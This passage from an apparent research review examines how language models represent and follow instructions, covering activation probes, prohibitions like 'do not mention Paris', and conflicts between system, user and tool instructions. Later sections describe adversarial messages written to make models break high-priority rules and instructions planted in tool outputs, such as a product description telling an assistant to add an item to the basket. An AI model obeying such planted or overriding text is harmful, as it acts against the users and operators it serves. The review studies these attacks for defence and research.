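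A reader could guess many of these instructions from the reply, since a reply in French suggests "answer in French". As a first control, the researchers therefore gave GPT-5.5 the reply without the activations. In a second, they kept the reply fixed but prevented its tokens from attending to the prompt while they recorded the activations. In a third, they replaced the user's message with a neutral placeholder. The table gives the percentage of instructions recovered.

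| Type of prompt | Normal activations | GPT-5.5, reply only | Attention to prompt blocked | User's message replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 97.7 | 91.9 | 93.0 | 83.4 |
| Constraints on role, style or format | 76.1 | 44.4 | 48.1 | 32.2 |
| Hidden objectives | 64.6 | 46.1 | 32.8 | 22.7 |
| Planted instructions | 68.5 | 53.6 | 41.2 | 38.7 |
| Average | 76.7 | 59.0 | 53.8 | 44.3 |

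For ordinary requests, nearly everything can be inferred from the reply alone. For constraints, the normal activations are far more informative than the controls, so the model seems to carry information about constraints from the prompt into the reply. The controls may exaggerate the gap, though. PRISM learned from about 280,000 examples how to break a prompt into a list of instructions, while GPT-5.5 had no such training. The blocked activations were also unlike any in PRISM's training data, which could explain part of the gap. A better control would train the same system on the text of the replies alone.

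PRISM's lists also don't show which instructions the model is following, because the correct answers record only what the prompt asked for. Qwen carried out none of 1,500 harmful requests from one benchmark, yet PRISM still recovered 61.5 percent of the harmful instructions. So the activations during a reply can contain an instruction that the model is refusing to follow.

### Predicting compliance before the reply

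Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, trained linear probes on activations recorded before the model wrote its answer, to predict whether the answer would follow the instruction. On new tasks with types of instruction the probes had been trained on, they reached an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88. On new types of instruction they scored 0.50 to 0.56, which is close to chance, and a larger test with 25 types gave similar results.

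Moving the activations along the probe's direction made models follow instructions more often than moving them along random directions did, without making the replies worse, so the direction has some influence on behaviour. But Heo and colleagues found that it relates more closely to the wording of the prompt than to the difficulty of the task or the instruction. Rewording a request without changing its meaning can alter both the activation and the model's chance of success, so the direction may separate wordings that the model handles well from wordings that it handles badly. The evidence about wording is thin, since the analysis used two Llama 2 models and 20 prompts, all of which forbade a keyword.

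A probe that reads the activation before the reply can at best estimate how likely the model is to comply, because that activation depends only on the prompt. If the model samples two replies to the same prompt and only one complies, the starting activation is identical in both cases, so the probe cannot distinguish them. Representing the likelihood of compliance is a weaker sense of "knowing" than registering that a particular reply has broken a rule.

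### Checking compliance during the reply

In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) trained probes on nine kinds of constraint, including word counts, JSON format, sentiment and formality, in three models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The probes' accuracy was about 50 percent just before the reply and 85 to 95 percent during it. They conclude that models monitor their compliance as they write and do little planning beforehand.

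The design can't support the conclusion about planning. The replies came from four language models and existing collections of text, and the researchers ran each prompt and reply through the probed model in one pass. Each position can attend only to earlier ones, so the activation before the reply can't contain information about which prewritten reply the researchers chose. Accuracy at that position should therefore be at chance whether or not the model plans its own replies, so the result doesn't conflict with Heo's.

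Both studies found little sign of a general compliance signal. A single probe trained on all nine constraints averaged 68 percent in Gemma, 72 in Llama and 63 in Qwen, while probes for individual constraints averaged about 75, 76 and 71 percent. All of these averages are lowered by including positions before the reply. Probes trained on one constraint mostly did poorly on others, although Llama's probe for topic reached 78 to 87 percent on sentiment and on leaving out a word.

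Even the high accuracy during the reply might not reflect compliance. A French reply complies with "answer in French" and violates "answer in English":

| Instruction | Language of the reply | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in French | French | yes |
| Answer in French | English | no |
| Answer in English | French | no |
| Answer in English | English | yes |

A probe that only detects French would classify the first two rows perfectly but get only half right across all four. To represent compliance, the model has to compare the reply with the instruction, much as it has to combine polarity with a fact to judge a negated statement. In Rocchetti and Ferrara's JSON task, the instruction is always to produce JSON, so a probe could succeed by detecting JSON without using the instruction. Their probes exceeded 90 percent on this task in the first layers.

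Other tasks vary what the prompt asks for, which makes this kind of shortcut harder. But the results for including and excluding a word still look suspicious. Both tasks depend on whether the word in the prompt appears in the reply, with the labels reversed, yet probes averaged 82 to 83 percent on exclusion and only 68 to 75 percent on inclusion. The models may process the two instructions differently, or the replies in the exclusion task may contain some other clue.

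To test whether the probes relied on general features of language, Rocchetti and Ferrara also gave the models open-ended text with no instruction. In Llama, this text mostly produced a weak signal in the parts of the activation that the probes used. In Qwen, the signal was often stronger than for text that followed or broke a constraint, so Qwen's probes seem to depend partly on features unrelated to instructions.

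### Why separable activations prove little

An added instruction can be easy to detect even if the model does nothing special with it. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) gave models thousands of questions with and without a sentence of about 15 tokens telling them to think step by step and show their reasoning. A linear classifier applied at the last token of the prompt separated the two versions almost perfectly from an early layer onward.

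This is less surprising than it sounds, because an activation contains thousands of numbers, and a small effect spread over many of them is easy to detect. If an added sentence shifts each of 100 independent numbers by half a standard deviation, a guess about whether the sentence was added would be right only about 60 percent of the time when based on one number. The sum of all 100 shifts by five of its own standard deviations, so a guess based on the sum would be right 99.4 percent of the time.

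An irrelevant sentence, such as one about the weather, might well have the same effect. Saglam and colleagues tested only the one instruction, so they can't rule this out. Their method also shows only that some plane separates the examples they used, not that the same plane would separate new ones. They do report that adding the average difference between the two versions at the last token made a model reason step by step without being told to. This is better evidence than separability, though they describe it as preliminary.

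Better comparisons would change the meaning of an instruction and keep everything else fixed. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) does this for models that act on instructions in a visual scene, pairing the same pixel-identical image with several instructions that refer to different objects. It also compares a model that doesn't follow instructions with a version that does. With text, one could compare "use three sentences" with "use four sentences", then test the probe on new wordings and new requests. Swapping the state between the two prompts should change the reply from three sentences to four, which a vector for brevity can't do.

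Testing whether a model represents its own compliance requires an intervention during the reply. Suppose a prompt tells the model to include the word "river", and the model has just done so. If an internal state records this, replacing it with the state from a similar reply that hasn't yet used the word should make the model more likely to write "river" again, but only when the prompt asked for it. If the swap makes "river" more likely whatever the instruction, the state promotes the word rather than tracking compliance.

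## What happens inside a model told not to say something

A prohibition such as "Do not mention Paris" combines a command with a negation and names the word the model has to avoid. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, call the resulting difficulty the Pink Elephant Problem, because people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. In their example, a chatbot helps British students apply to British universities, and its system message forbids it to bring up American ones. When the conversation turns to Stanford, it replies that Stanford is an amazing school.

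They gave models conversations that led up to a forbidden topic, and GPT-4 judged whether the next reply mentioned it.

| Model | Mentions without the ban (%) | Mentions with the ban (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33 | 36 |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34 | 34 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33 | 25 |
| GPT-4 | 33 | 13 |
| OpenHermes 7B, after extra training | 34 | 17 |
| OpenHermes 13B, after extra training | 34 | 15 |

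The extra training used pairs of replies, one that mentions the forbidden topic and a revision that avoids it. The test used new topics, so these models had learned to avoid whatever topic the prompt banned. OpenHermes 7B mentioned the topic 3 points more often when told to avoid it, but that difference is small, and the ban may have had no effect. The judge also counted indirect mentions, so a refusal to discuss American universities might have counted as a failure.

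Newer models can do much better. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two of them play Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using a list of forbidden ones, with 194 Italian cards. When the prompt didn't mention the forbidden words, 34.0 percent of Gemma 3 4B's descriptions happened to comply with the rules. When the prompt banned those words, 91.2 percent did. With the ban, gpt-oss-20b complied 72.2 percent of the time without written reasoning and 97.4 percent with it.

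### The white bear experiment

The idea that a ban can backfire comes from psychology. In 1987, Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people not to think about a white bear. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025) reviews the research that followed. In the usual design, participants signal whenever the white bear comes to mind. One group has to suppress the thought for a few minutes, and afterwards everyone may think about anything. The group that suppressed the thought often reports it more then than the other group does, an effect known as ironic rebound.

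According to *Taming the white bear*, Wegner first explained this mainly by association. People distract themselves with whatever is around them, and those things later remind them of the bear. Wegner later proposed that suppression involves an effortful search for other things to think about and an automatic check for the unwanted thought. The check keeps the thought of the bear easy to bring to mind, so it returns when the effort stops or when another task takes up the person's attention.

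The evidence is weaker than the experiment's fame suggests. People usually do have a thought less often while they are trying to suppress it, except perhaps when they are also busy with something else. The later rebound was no longer statistically significant after a meta-analysis corrected for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects.

Experiments on language models usually measure the forbidden word while the ban is still in force. Their results are therefore more comparable to the increase that people may show while suppressing a thought under mental load than to the rebound afterwards. If a banned word is more likely than a word the prompt doesn't mention, the cause may be the mention rather than the ban. To isolate the effect of the ban, an experiment has to include a comparison prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it.

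### How often a ban fails

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how the failure of a ban depends on how likely the word was to begin with. The study used 2,500 prompts, each with one obvious single-word answer, such as "The chemical symbol for gold is" or the idiom "A bird in the hand is worth two in the". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received each prompt with the instruction to answer in one word, and again with an added sentence such as "Do not use the word 'bush' in your answer." Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the ban, 40,000 in all, and fitted this formula:

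P(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76·P₀)

P₀ is the probability of the word without the ban, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For a word with P₀ = 0.1, the sum in brackets is −2.67 and the predicted violation rate is about 6 percent. For P₀ = 0.9, the sum is −0.47 and the rate is about 39 percent. The observed rates were:

| P₀ | Prompts | Answers that used the forbidden word (%) |
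|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9 |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9 |

Banning a word the model is likely to say usually makes that word less likely, although the paper's subtitle is "Why Negative Constraints Backfire". A word that Qwen would have given nine times out of ten appears about four times out of ten when it is banned. The formula predicts that a ban will backfire only when P₀ is below about 0.06, because even at P₀ = 0 it gives a violation rate of 5 percent. A smooth curve may be inaccurate at its edge, but Rana found that when the model failed on an unlikely word, the ban had typically made that word more probable.

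The task also forces the model to break the ban or give a wrong answer if the only correct answer is "Au" and it may write only one word. Some violations may therefore reflect a tendency to favor correct answers. The pattern resembles the one in factual negation, where models repeated "Madrid" more often the more confident they had been. Taboo is a fairer test of whether a model can obey a ban because there are many ways to describe a word without using it.

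### Where successes and failures diverge

To find where in Qwen the ban succeeds or fails, Rana divided the prompts into 624 failures, in which the forbidden word was still the model's most probable answer, and 1,876 successes. Under the logit lens, the forbidden word gains probability only in the late layers, which is also where the two groups separate.

Rana then calculated how much each attention and MLP output adds to the forbidden word's logit. In layers 22 to 27, the last six of the model's 28, MLPs raised the logit in both groups, and attention lowered it in the last few layers. For words with P₀ of at least 0.8, the MLP in layer 27 added 9.7 to the logit in successes and 12.4 in failures, while attention subtracted 1.2 in successes and 0.8 in failures. Without the ban, the contributions in the two groups were nearly identical, so the differences are due to the ban and not just to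 some words being more likely from the start.

These numbers cover only the forbidden word's logit. The MLPs raise it more in failures, but part of that effect might also have raised the logits of rival answers. Measuring the gap between the forbidden word's logit and that of the best permitted answer would rule this out.

Rana also patched activations from the run without the ban into the run with it, at the last position. In layers 0 to 17 this had almost no effect, because later layers could still copy information about the ban from other positions. In successes, patching layer 26 raised the forbidden word's probability by 24 points, and patching layer 27 raised it by 38. The layer 27 result is true almost by definition, because no layers follow it and the patched model therefore gives the answer it would have given without the ban.

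In failures, the same patch *lowered* the word's probability, by up to 15 points in layer 24. Rana takes this as a sign that the ban had primed the word. But the 250 patched prompts came in equal numbers from the five ranges of P₀, whereas most failures in the full data involve words with high P₀. A word with low P₀ can become the top answer only if something raises its probability, so this sample overrepresents failures in which the ban raised it.

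### A sign of failure that was just as common in successes

The January 2026 version of Rana's paper reported that in 87.5 percent of failures, the model attended more to the forbidden word in the instruction than to "do not". It concluded that naming the word had primed the model to say it, but didn't report how often the same attention pattern occurred when the model obeyed.

The revised version reports that Qwen attended more to the forbidden word than to "do not" in 89.6 percent of failures and 92.6 percent of successes. This attention pattern is therefore normal when Qwen processes a ban and can't explain why some bans fail. The published counts imply that about 24 percent of prompts with the pattern ended in failure, compared with about 32 percent of those without it.

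This makes sense because an attention head may either copy a word it attends to or lower that word's logit, and the attention weights look the same in both cases. A model told to avoid "bush" still needs information about which word to avoid.

Rana also corrected several errors in the original code and reran all the experiments. The code had counted some spellings of a word more than once when calculating P₀, left out the chat format Qwen was trained on, and reused activations that earlier patches had already changed.

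The results still support a weaker form of the priming explanation. The ban raised the probability of the forbidden word in 27.2 percent of failures, compared with 12.8 percent of successes. In another 39.9 percent of failures, the ban lowered the probability by more than 10 points, but not enough to prevent the failure, and in the rest it changed the probability little. Some of the difference between failures and successes follows from how Rana defines them, because a word can be the top answer under the ban only if its probability is still high. Rana recommends not naming the forbidden word, for instance by banning all cities instead of Paris, but didn't test whether this works.

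### What Mann and colleagues measured as rebound

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report that a ban makes a word more likely in nearly all of nine models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. They wrote about 5,000 prompts such as "Write about animals on a farm. Do not mention sheep." Up to 1,024 tokens of other text followed, and they then measured the probability that the next token was "sheep". The added text was on the same topic, grammatical filler, or a restatement of what came before. Their measure is:

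rebound = log₂ P(word) − average log₂ P(word) after the longest added texts

A rebound of 10 bits means the word is about 1,000 times as probable as it is after the longest texts. Rebound appeared immediately after the ban and was usually strongest with text on the same topic and weakest with restatements. GPT-OSS-20B was the only model that showed little or no rebound.

The comparison assumes that after a very long text the ban no longer has any effect and the word has returned to its natural probability. But the effect of mentioning sheep has faded by then too. Language models tend to repeat words that have appeared recently, so a prompt with "Sheep are animals" in place of the ban might show the same decline. Text about cows and pigs also makes "sheep" more likely, whether or not the prompt forbids it. Mann and colleagues define a comparison with prompts that have no ban, but their main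 results don't use it, and those prompts don't mention the word.

The scale is logarithmic, so a large rebound can also be unimportant in practice. A rise from one in a billion to one in a million is about 10 bits, and the model would still almost never say the word. The study measured probabilities, not written replies, so it doesn't show how often the models broke the ban. Several of them, including GPT-2, were base models never trained to follow instructions.

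The team also disabled the attention heads of Llama 3 8B Instruct one at a time. Of more than 1,000 heads, 15 to 20 accounted for at least 80 percent of the rebound. The strongest suppressing heads were mostly in layers 8 to 13 and the strongest amplifying ones in layers 12 to 17. These heads might suppress or amplify the word in any text that contains it. Repeating the experiment with a prompt that mentions sheep without banning them would show whether the heads' effects depend on the ban.

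### Reading a forbidden concept from the activations

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, included the condition that Mann's main comparison lacks. They wrote 136 requests about 17 concepts, such as "Describe an arctic environment" for the white bear. Each request had five versions: the request alone, with "Include white bear in the description", with "Do not mention white bear", and with each of two other bans. They trained linear probes on separate sentences with and without the concept, then used the probes to estimate, from 0 to 1, whether the concept was present in a model's activations.

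The table gives average scores for Llama 3.1 8B, from activations at the tokens associated with the concept.

| Layer | No mention | Banned | Requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.219 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| 4 | 0.073 | 0.883 | 0.873 |
| 16 | 0.260 | 0.829 | 0.895 |
| 32 | 0.258 | 0.846 | 0.870 |

In most layers, a banned concept was far easier to read than an absent one and slightly harder to read than one the prompt asked for. Ramnauth and Scassellati accept that this isn't a full white bear effect, which would require the banned concept to be easier to read than the requested one. It was easier to read in some early layers. The margin was small at the concept's own tokens, but at the last token in layer 3 the banned concept scored 0.667 and the requested one 0.366. The prompts' wording may explain this larger gap, because the ban ends with "white bear" and the request ends with "in the description".

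A probe would be expected to find "white bear" in a prompt that contains those words. At layer 0, where the scores come from the embeddings, the banned concept already scored 0.583 higher than the absent one. After the last layer, the difference was 0.588. This large gap therefore shows little more than that the words are in the prompt.

The small gap between banned and requested concepts is more informative, because both prompts contain the words. The gap is zero in the embeddings and reaches about 0.07 in the middle layers, which suggests that the ban slightly weakens the concept, although the surrounding words also differ. The difference is clearer in the activation at the last token, from which the model predicts the first word of its reply. The banned concept is most readable there in layers 1 to 4 and then fades, while the requested concept is readable throughout the middle and later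 layers.

### Bans that describe the concept without naming it

Ramnauth and Scassellati answer the objection by testing a ban that doesn't name the animal: "Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions." Averaged over tokens and layers, the probe scores for this condition still fell between those for the other two in all three models tested.

| Model | No mention | Banned by description | Requested by name |
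|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.138 | 0.553 | 0.772 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.088 | 0.459 | 0.550 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.131 | 0.537 | 0.708 |

So the probes don't depend on the exact name, but they may still depend on individual words in the description, since "white" and "mammal" are clues to a polar bear. In Mistral, the difference between the described and the absent concept was largest at layer 0, before the network has combined any of the words. In Llama, it was largest at layer 1, shrank in the middle layers and grew again in the late ones. The late growth is better evidence that the model had identified the animal from the description.

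Even then, the result would be about the effect of the description, not the ban. The study has no prompt that says "Include a large white mammal living in arctic regions", so it can't show whether forbidding a described concept strengthens it, weakens it or leaves it unchanged.

Ramnauth and Scassellati also claim that a forbidden concept leaks into the reply. The average similarity in meaning between the replies and the concept rose from 0.275 without a ban to 0.284 with one. However, an unrelated ban, such as "Do not mention flowers", raised it to 0.299. Adding any prohibition seems to raise this score, so the rise is weak evidence that the forbidden concept itself is leaking.

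The reported rate of 0 percent for open violations is also to be expected, because the researchers excluded replies that used the forbidden words. Of 408 replies, 375 remained. If all 33 missing replies were violations, the true rate was about 8 percent, close to the 10 percent of replies that mentioned the concept without a ban.

### Looking at text that doesn't contain the word

Measuring the concept outside the prompt answers the objection better. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or to write the same sentence while *not* thinking about it. Lindsey then compared the activations at the tokens of the written sentence with a vector for the word.

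In every model, the activations were closer to the word's vector after a prompt to think about the word than after a prompt not to. Even after a prompt not to, the activations in most models were closer to that word's vector than to the vectors for other words. Telling a model not to think about aquariums can therefore leave a trace of aquariums in its activations during later text that doesn't mention them.

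Negation matters here mainly as part of an instruction. When the prompt contained "There is no such thing as aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums", the difference from the affirmative version was much smaller or absent. If the models had only reacted to "not" near the word, these statements should have had a similar effect. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found the same contrast in a model that also processes images. While the model wrote "This is a photo of a" followed by the name of another object, 95 to 99 percent of concepts were stronger in layers 37 to 61 when imagined than when forbidden. Unrelated concepts showed no consistent difference.

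The contrast might arise because "think about" strengthens the concept, not because "don't think about" weakens it. The concept may still leave a trace under "don't think about" simply because some attention heads probably carry information from earlier words to later positions regardless of the instruction.

In Lindsey's experiments, the trace of the concept was still present in the final layer of the older Claude 3 models, where it could affect the next word. In Claude Opus 4.1, it had fallen to the baseline by that layer, even when the model was told to think about aquariums. Opus 4.1 can evidently represent a concept in its middle layers while writing about something else.

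### Whether a ban removes the concept

The evidence suggests that a ban mostly prevents a model from expressing a concept, and at most weakens the model's internal representation of it. A vector that Stolfo and colleagues derived from prompts forbidding a word made the word more likely, so the model's activations at the end of such a prompt still contain something that can promote the word, even if the rest of the model's processing usually outweighs it.

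Candussio and colleagues compared the written ban in Taboo with two other ways of enforcing the rules. The first blocked the forbidden words at the output by setting their logits to minus infinity, which doesn't change how the model computes each prediction. In one version of this method, 98.5 percent of Gemma's descriptions complied. The second steered the activations away from autoencoder features for the forbidden words without telling the model about the ban, and only 55.7 percent of descriptions complied. When Gemma then had to guess the words, the right one was among its ten most likely guesses for 21.1 percent of the steered descriptions and 11.3 percent of those written under the ban. The features may have been poor matches for the concepts, since the researchers chose one per word from a single short sentence. Still, the comparison shows that a model can reliably avoid a word while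 its internal representation of the concept remains intact.

A model may need a forbidden concept in order to avoid mentioning it. To leave out "sheep" 200 tokens into a story, the model must still have access to the information that sheep are forbidden. The ban is still in its context, so attention can retrieve it at any time. People who repeatedly suppress a memorised word, by contrast, later find it harder to recall, sometimes even when given a new clue. Niczyporuk describes this as evidence that suppression weakens the memory itself. A ban in a prompt can't cause this kind of forgetting because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

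It is still unknown whether the lingering concept helps the model obey or makes it more likely to disobey, and Ramnauth and Scassellati point out that their correlations can't settle this. An experimenter could test it by erasing "sheep" from the activations at the positions of the reply while leaving the prompt unchanged. If the model then wrote "sheep" more often, the concept had been helping it obey, and if it wrote the word less often, the opposite was true.

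## Whose instruction wins when sources conflict

If a company tells a model to reply only in English and a user asks it to reply in French, the model can't follow both instructions. Developers usually publish which instruction should take priority, and researchers can count how often models follow that one.

### The published order and how models learn it

OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks the developer's message above the user's when the two conflict. In the same year, Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed a general instruction hierarchy that ranks the system message first, the user's message second and text from tools last. OpenAI later added the developer role between system and user.

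Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the rule as a procedure. It starts with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and goes through the roles from the highest priority to the lowest. Cᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of role i:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one reply is in both sets

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

The user can therefore add to the company's instructions but can't cancel them. Suppose the company requires English, and the user asks for French and for fewer than 50 words. No English reply can satisfy both of the user's requests, so the formula drops both, including the word limit. Guo and colleagues' own description is more sensible because it ignores only the conflicting instruction. Applying the formula to one instruction at a time gives that result.

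To teach a model this order, Wallace and colleagues generated prompts whose instructions agreed or conflicted, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to ignore the lower-priority instruction when they conflicted (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026, *Position, Role or Label?*). Newer methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This works best when a program can score the replies. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) describes a dataset for this kind of training, VerIH, which combines agreeing and conflicting prompts with rule-based rewards.

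Each task in Guo and colleagues' dataset has a high-priority instruction (such as "Output must be valid JSON"), a short program that checks the reply, and a gap for a lower-priority message. A second model fills the gap with a message meant to make the model in training break the instruction, tests it, and revises it until it runs out of attempts. A model could do well on many of these tasks by refusing everything, so some tasks contain harmless requests that only look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the prompt describes as not confidential.

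This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 robustness tests from 84.1 to 94.1 percent, and its score against human testers who adapted their attacks from 63.8 to 88.2 percent. But the improvement depended on which roles were in conflict. On one set of OpenAI's internal tests, the model's score rose from 84 to 95 percent for conflicts between system and user and from 83 to 95 percent for those between developer and user, but stayed at 86 percent for those between system and developer. If the model had learned a single ranking that it could apply to any two roles, one would expect the system-developer score to improve too.

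OpenAI also trained its gpt-oss models to rank system, developer and user messages in that order. The models' weights are public, so outside researchers can test what this training achieved.

### Six pairs of incompatible constraints

Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, tested six models from 2024 on conflicts that a program can score. They took 100 open-ended tasks, such as "Write a blog post about a trip to Japan", and combined each with six pairs of constraints:

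- write only in English, or only in French
- use all capitals, or all lowercase
- write at least 300 words, or fewer than 50
- write at least 10 sentences, or fewer than 5
- include the words "awesome" and "need", or avoid them
- use "like" at least five times, or less than twice

In the basic set-up, the system message contained one constraint, and the user's message contained the task and the other constraint. Geng and colleagues ran every pair in both directions, for a total of 100 × 6 × 2 = 1,200 prompts. They then counted the replies that met only the system's constraint, only the user's, or neither. A reply in both English and French counted as neither.

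The table gives the percentage of replies that met the constraint when there was only one, and the percentage that met only the system message's constraint when there were two. In the "emphasised" version, the system message also included "You must always follow this constraint".

| Model | One constraint | Conflict, basic | Conflict, emphasised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 11.8 |
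| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 31.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 32.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 63.8 |

Averaged over all versions of the prompts, the models followed the system message's constraint over the conflicting one between 9.6 percent of the time (Qwen) and 45.8 percent (GPT-4o mini). They could nearly always do what the system message required, so inability doesn't explain the low rates. Longer and more realistic prompts didn't solve the problem.

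All six models were also biased towards lowercase, more sentences and avoiding the keywords. Each constraint was in the system message half of the time, so a model guided only by these biases would follow the system message in 50 percent of the replies that met exactly one constraint. GPT-4o mini did so in 47.5 percent, Claude in 23.6 percent and Qwen in 14.4 percent. Claude and Qwen evidently responded to some difference between the two messages that favoured the user's. That difference might be the role, but it might also be that the user's constraint came later or was next to the task.

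### CEOs, scientific journals and majorities

Geng and colleagues also put both constraints in a single user message and attributed them to different sources. In one version, the CEO "requires" one constraint and an intern "requires" the other. In another, a paper in *Nature* recommends one and a personal blog suggests the other. In a third, over 90 percent of surveyed professionals favor one and a single participant favors the other. They varied the order of the constraints and which source each was attributed to. Of the replies that met exactly one constraint, the table gives the percentage that met the one from the higher-status source.

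| Model | System message | CEO | *Nature* paper | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.4 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 77.8 |

Geng and colleagues attribute this to pre-training. Ordinary text contains many examples of people deferring to bosses, experts and majorities, whereas models encounter system and user roles only in later training. The social patterns may therefore influence the model's behaviour more than those roles do.

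Their comparison makes the social cues look stronger than they are. The system's constraint always came first, so any advantage for the later constraint counts against the system message. That advantage cancels out for the CEO, whose constraint came first only half of the time. It is fairer to compare the social cues with 50 percent. By that standard, the CEO barely influenced Qwen, and Claude met the intern's constraint about twice as often as the CEO's, which the pre-training explanation doesn't predict. Only the majority's backing made all three models more likely to meet a constraint, and for Claude even this effect depended on order. An extended 2025 version of *Control Illusion* reports that Claude met the majority's constraint in 75.6 percent of all replies with one order and 30.8 percent with the other.

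Models may also respond to social cues because they are inferring what the user wants. The user writes the whole prompt, and someone who writes that the CEO requires ten sentences and an intern requires fewer than five probably wants ten. Instruction tuning also encourages this kind of inference. All three models had been instruction-tuned, so the results can't show when they learned to respond to these cues. Running the same prompts on base models would help decide between the two explanations.

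### Separating role from position

A system message differs from a user message in its role, its position at the start, and often its policy-like wording. When a model ignores the system message, any of these differences could be the reason. Geng and colleagues' baseline doesn't separate them, because putting both constraints into one user message removes both the system role and the boundary between messages. A similar comparison in Balp-Straffon and colleagues' study of how models choose sides has the same problem.

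Whether two conflicting instructions share a message strongly affects which one the model follows. Laddha and colleagues tested conflicts between a line from the user and a saved note, both in the user role. When the two lines were in one message, models followed the first in 72 to 95 percent of the replies that followed either line, depending on the model. When each line had its own message, that range fell to 23 to 63 percent. An experimenter who splits one user message into a system message and a user message could therefore mistake an effect of the message boundary for an effect of the role.

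Laddha and colleagues tested 14 open models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families. They ran the Qwen models with and without written reasoning, for a total of 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Their 1,080 scenarios cover which tool to call first, where to save a file, how to format an output, what order to take three steps in, and whether to carry out an action. A program scored every reply.

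To isolate the effect of the message's role, the researchers put an instruction such as "Name every field in camelCase" under the label "Operator policy for this deployment." They sent this text either as a real system message (a developer message for gpt-oss) or as a user message. The competing instruction came from the user, a tool or a saved note, and the order of the messages stayed the same. Because every version included the label, the test measures only what the role adds to it.

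When the operator's instruction came first, the real role usually didn't help it win. Across all tasks, the role lowered the instruction's share of wins by 5 to 38 percentage points in every Qwen model. In tasks about calling a tool or saving a file, it lowered the share by 6 to 49 points in all 26 combinations.

Part of the reason may be that the chat formats put descriptions of the available tools in the system or developer message. The operator's instruction is next to these descriptions in one version and after them in the other. In format tasks, which offer no tools for the task itself, the real role did not lower the share in any of the 26 combinations. But the tool descriptions can't be the whole explanation, because tasks about the order of steps and about refusing an action also include them, and there the developer role raised gpt-oss's share by 19 to 26 points.

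The role has its clearest intended effect in gpt-oss when the operator's instruction comes last. Both gpt-oss models followed that instruction over the conflicting one about 88 percent of the time when it was in a developer message, compared with 54 and 63 percent when the same labelled text was in a user message. The wording and position were identical, so this difference is good evidence that the role itself influences gpt-oss.

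Position mattered more than role in Qwen 3. Moving the real system message from first to last raised the share of conflicts it won by 20 to 48 percentage points, but even then it won most conflicts in only 3 of 10 combinations. When neither instruction came from the system message, the earlier one won 11 to 31 percent of conflicts. The older Qwen model in Geng's study followed the system message 14.4 percent of the time, which is within that range. A preference for the later message could therefore explain Geng's Qwen result without any effect of role, though the models and tasks differ.

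The contrast between the families fits the way OpenAI trained gpt-oss, but it doesn't prove that the training caused it. The chat formats also differ, and there are only two gpt-oss models. The percentages also leave out replies that follow neither instruction. When the operator's instruction came first, the smaller gpt-oss model followed it in 63 percent of the remaining replies and the larger one in 76 percent. With the excluded replies counted, the figures fall to 35 and 51 percent.

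### Conflicts with text from tools

When a user asks only for a product's price, the assistant may find "Add this item to the basket" in the product description. Under the hierarchy, the assistant should ignore this instruction. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested such cases in *IH-Benchmark*, alongside conflicts between system and user instructions. The first version of their benchmark covered 37 model variants and 2,336 scenarios.

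Researchers concluded that how closely a model follows the system message does not reliably predict how it treats text from tools. Grok 4.20 with reasoning, for example, followed the system message in 96.9 percent of conflicts with the user, but resisted instructions in tool outputs only 65.6 percent of the time. For Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, the figures were 79.1 and 29.6 percent.

A revised version with 32 model configurations softens this conclusion. The two scores correlate strongly across models (r = 0.83), so models that respect the system message tend to resist tool text as well. McCauley and colleagues now write only that a good score on one does not guarantee a good score on the other. A single model can be far from the trend, so a developer still has to test both.

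Resistance also depends on the action requested in the tool text. In the first version, models resisted instructions to close support tickets in bulk 97.2 percent of the time, but resisted adding an unrequested disclaimer only 50.4 percent of the time. A model that ranked tool text below the user's message would reject both. McCauley and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models less likely to take drastic actions, whoever requests them. A high score on requests for drastic actions is therefore weak evidence that the model's response depends on the instruction's source.

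### Not registering a source, or giving it no weight

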